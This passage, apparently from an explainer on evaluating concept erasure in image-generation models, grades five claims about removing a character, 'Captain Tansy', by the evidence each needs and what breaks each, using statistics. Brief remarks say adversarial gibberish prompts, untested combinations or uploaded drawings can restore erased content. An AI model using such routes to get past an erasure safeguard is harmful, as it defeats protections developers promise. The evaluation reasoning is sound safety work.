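| Her name no longer works | Hundreds of clean pictures from varied prompts that use the name | A description brings her back |
| Descriptions and subtypes fail | Clean pictures from name-free prompts that worked before the edit | An untested combination brings her back |
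| The tested combinations fail | A published list, enough pictures for each, and allowed combinations that still work | A combination outside the list brings her back |
| The model matches a never-trained reference | The same probes on both models, with a stated limit on the difference | Both models build her from parts |
| No input can produce her | A proof that covers every input the user can give | Nothing, if the proof and the specification are right |

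The second claim requires descriptions that identify the target. In *EMMA*, four English speakers read 94 of the name-free descriptions and chose the concept from five options. They were right 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones, but only 80% for art styles. When people can't tell whose style a description refers to, a model's failure to produce that style is weak evidence that it was erased.

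"Subtypes" of Tansy would include Tansy as a cub or in a Christmas special. *SELECT* tested "domestic dog", "canine" and "pet dog" as synonyms for "dog". A model could stop drawing dogs for all three prompts and still draw poodles, so that test supports a claim about synonyms but not about subtypes.

The fourth claim corresponds to what *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) calls exact unlearning. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that developers rarely have the retrained model, and that a developer who had it could use it instead of unlearning.

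Finding no difference from a reference model is not enough, because a small test could miss a real difference. The developer has to say in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, then collect enough pictures to rule out a larger one. A model can satisfy this claim and still fail the second, because the reference model may draw Tansy from a full description too.

The fifth claim is close to a common goal of unlearning in generative models, which Yeats and colleagues describe as preventing a specified output "from any possible input". Sampling can't establish it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word prompts. If the developer tests a billion of them at random and never sees Captain Tansy, the upper limit on the rate is three in a billion, which still allows $3 \times 10^{31}$ prompts that produce the character. Most of the $10^{40}$ prompts are gibberish,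 but they still matter because adversarial prompts are often gibberish too.

*Missing data as data* notes that finding no cases is stronger evidence when the sample includes nearly the whole population. If only 1,140 combinations were possible, each with one fixed prompt and seed, the developer could check them all. Nobody can come close to that with free text and random seeds.

A low rate also matters less when people look for exceptions on purpose, because an attacker learns from each failed attempt and needs to succeed only once. If the website later lets users upload pictures, the original tests won't cover someone who uploads a drawing of Captain Tansy and asks for a new background.
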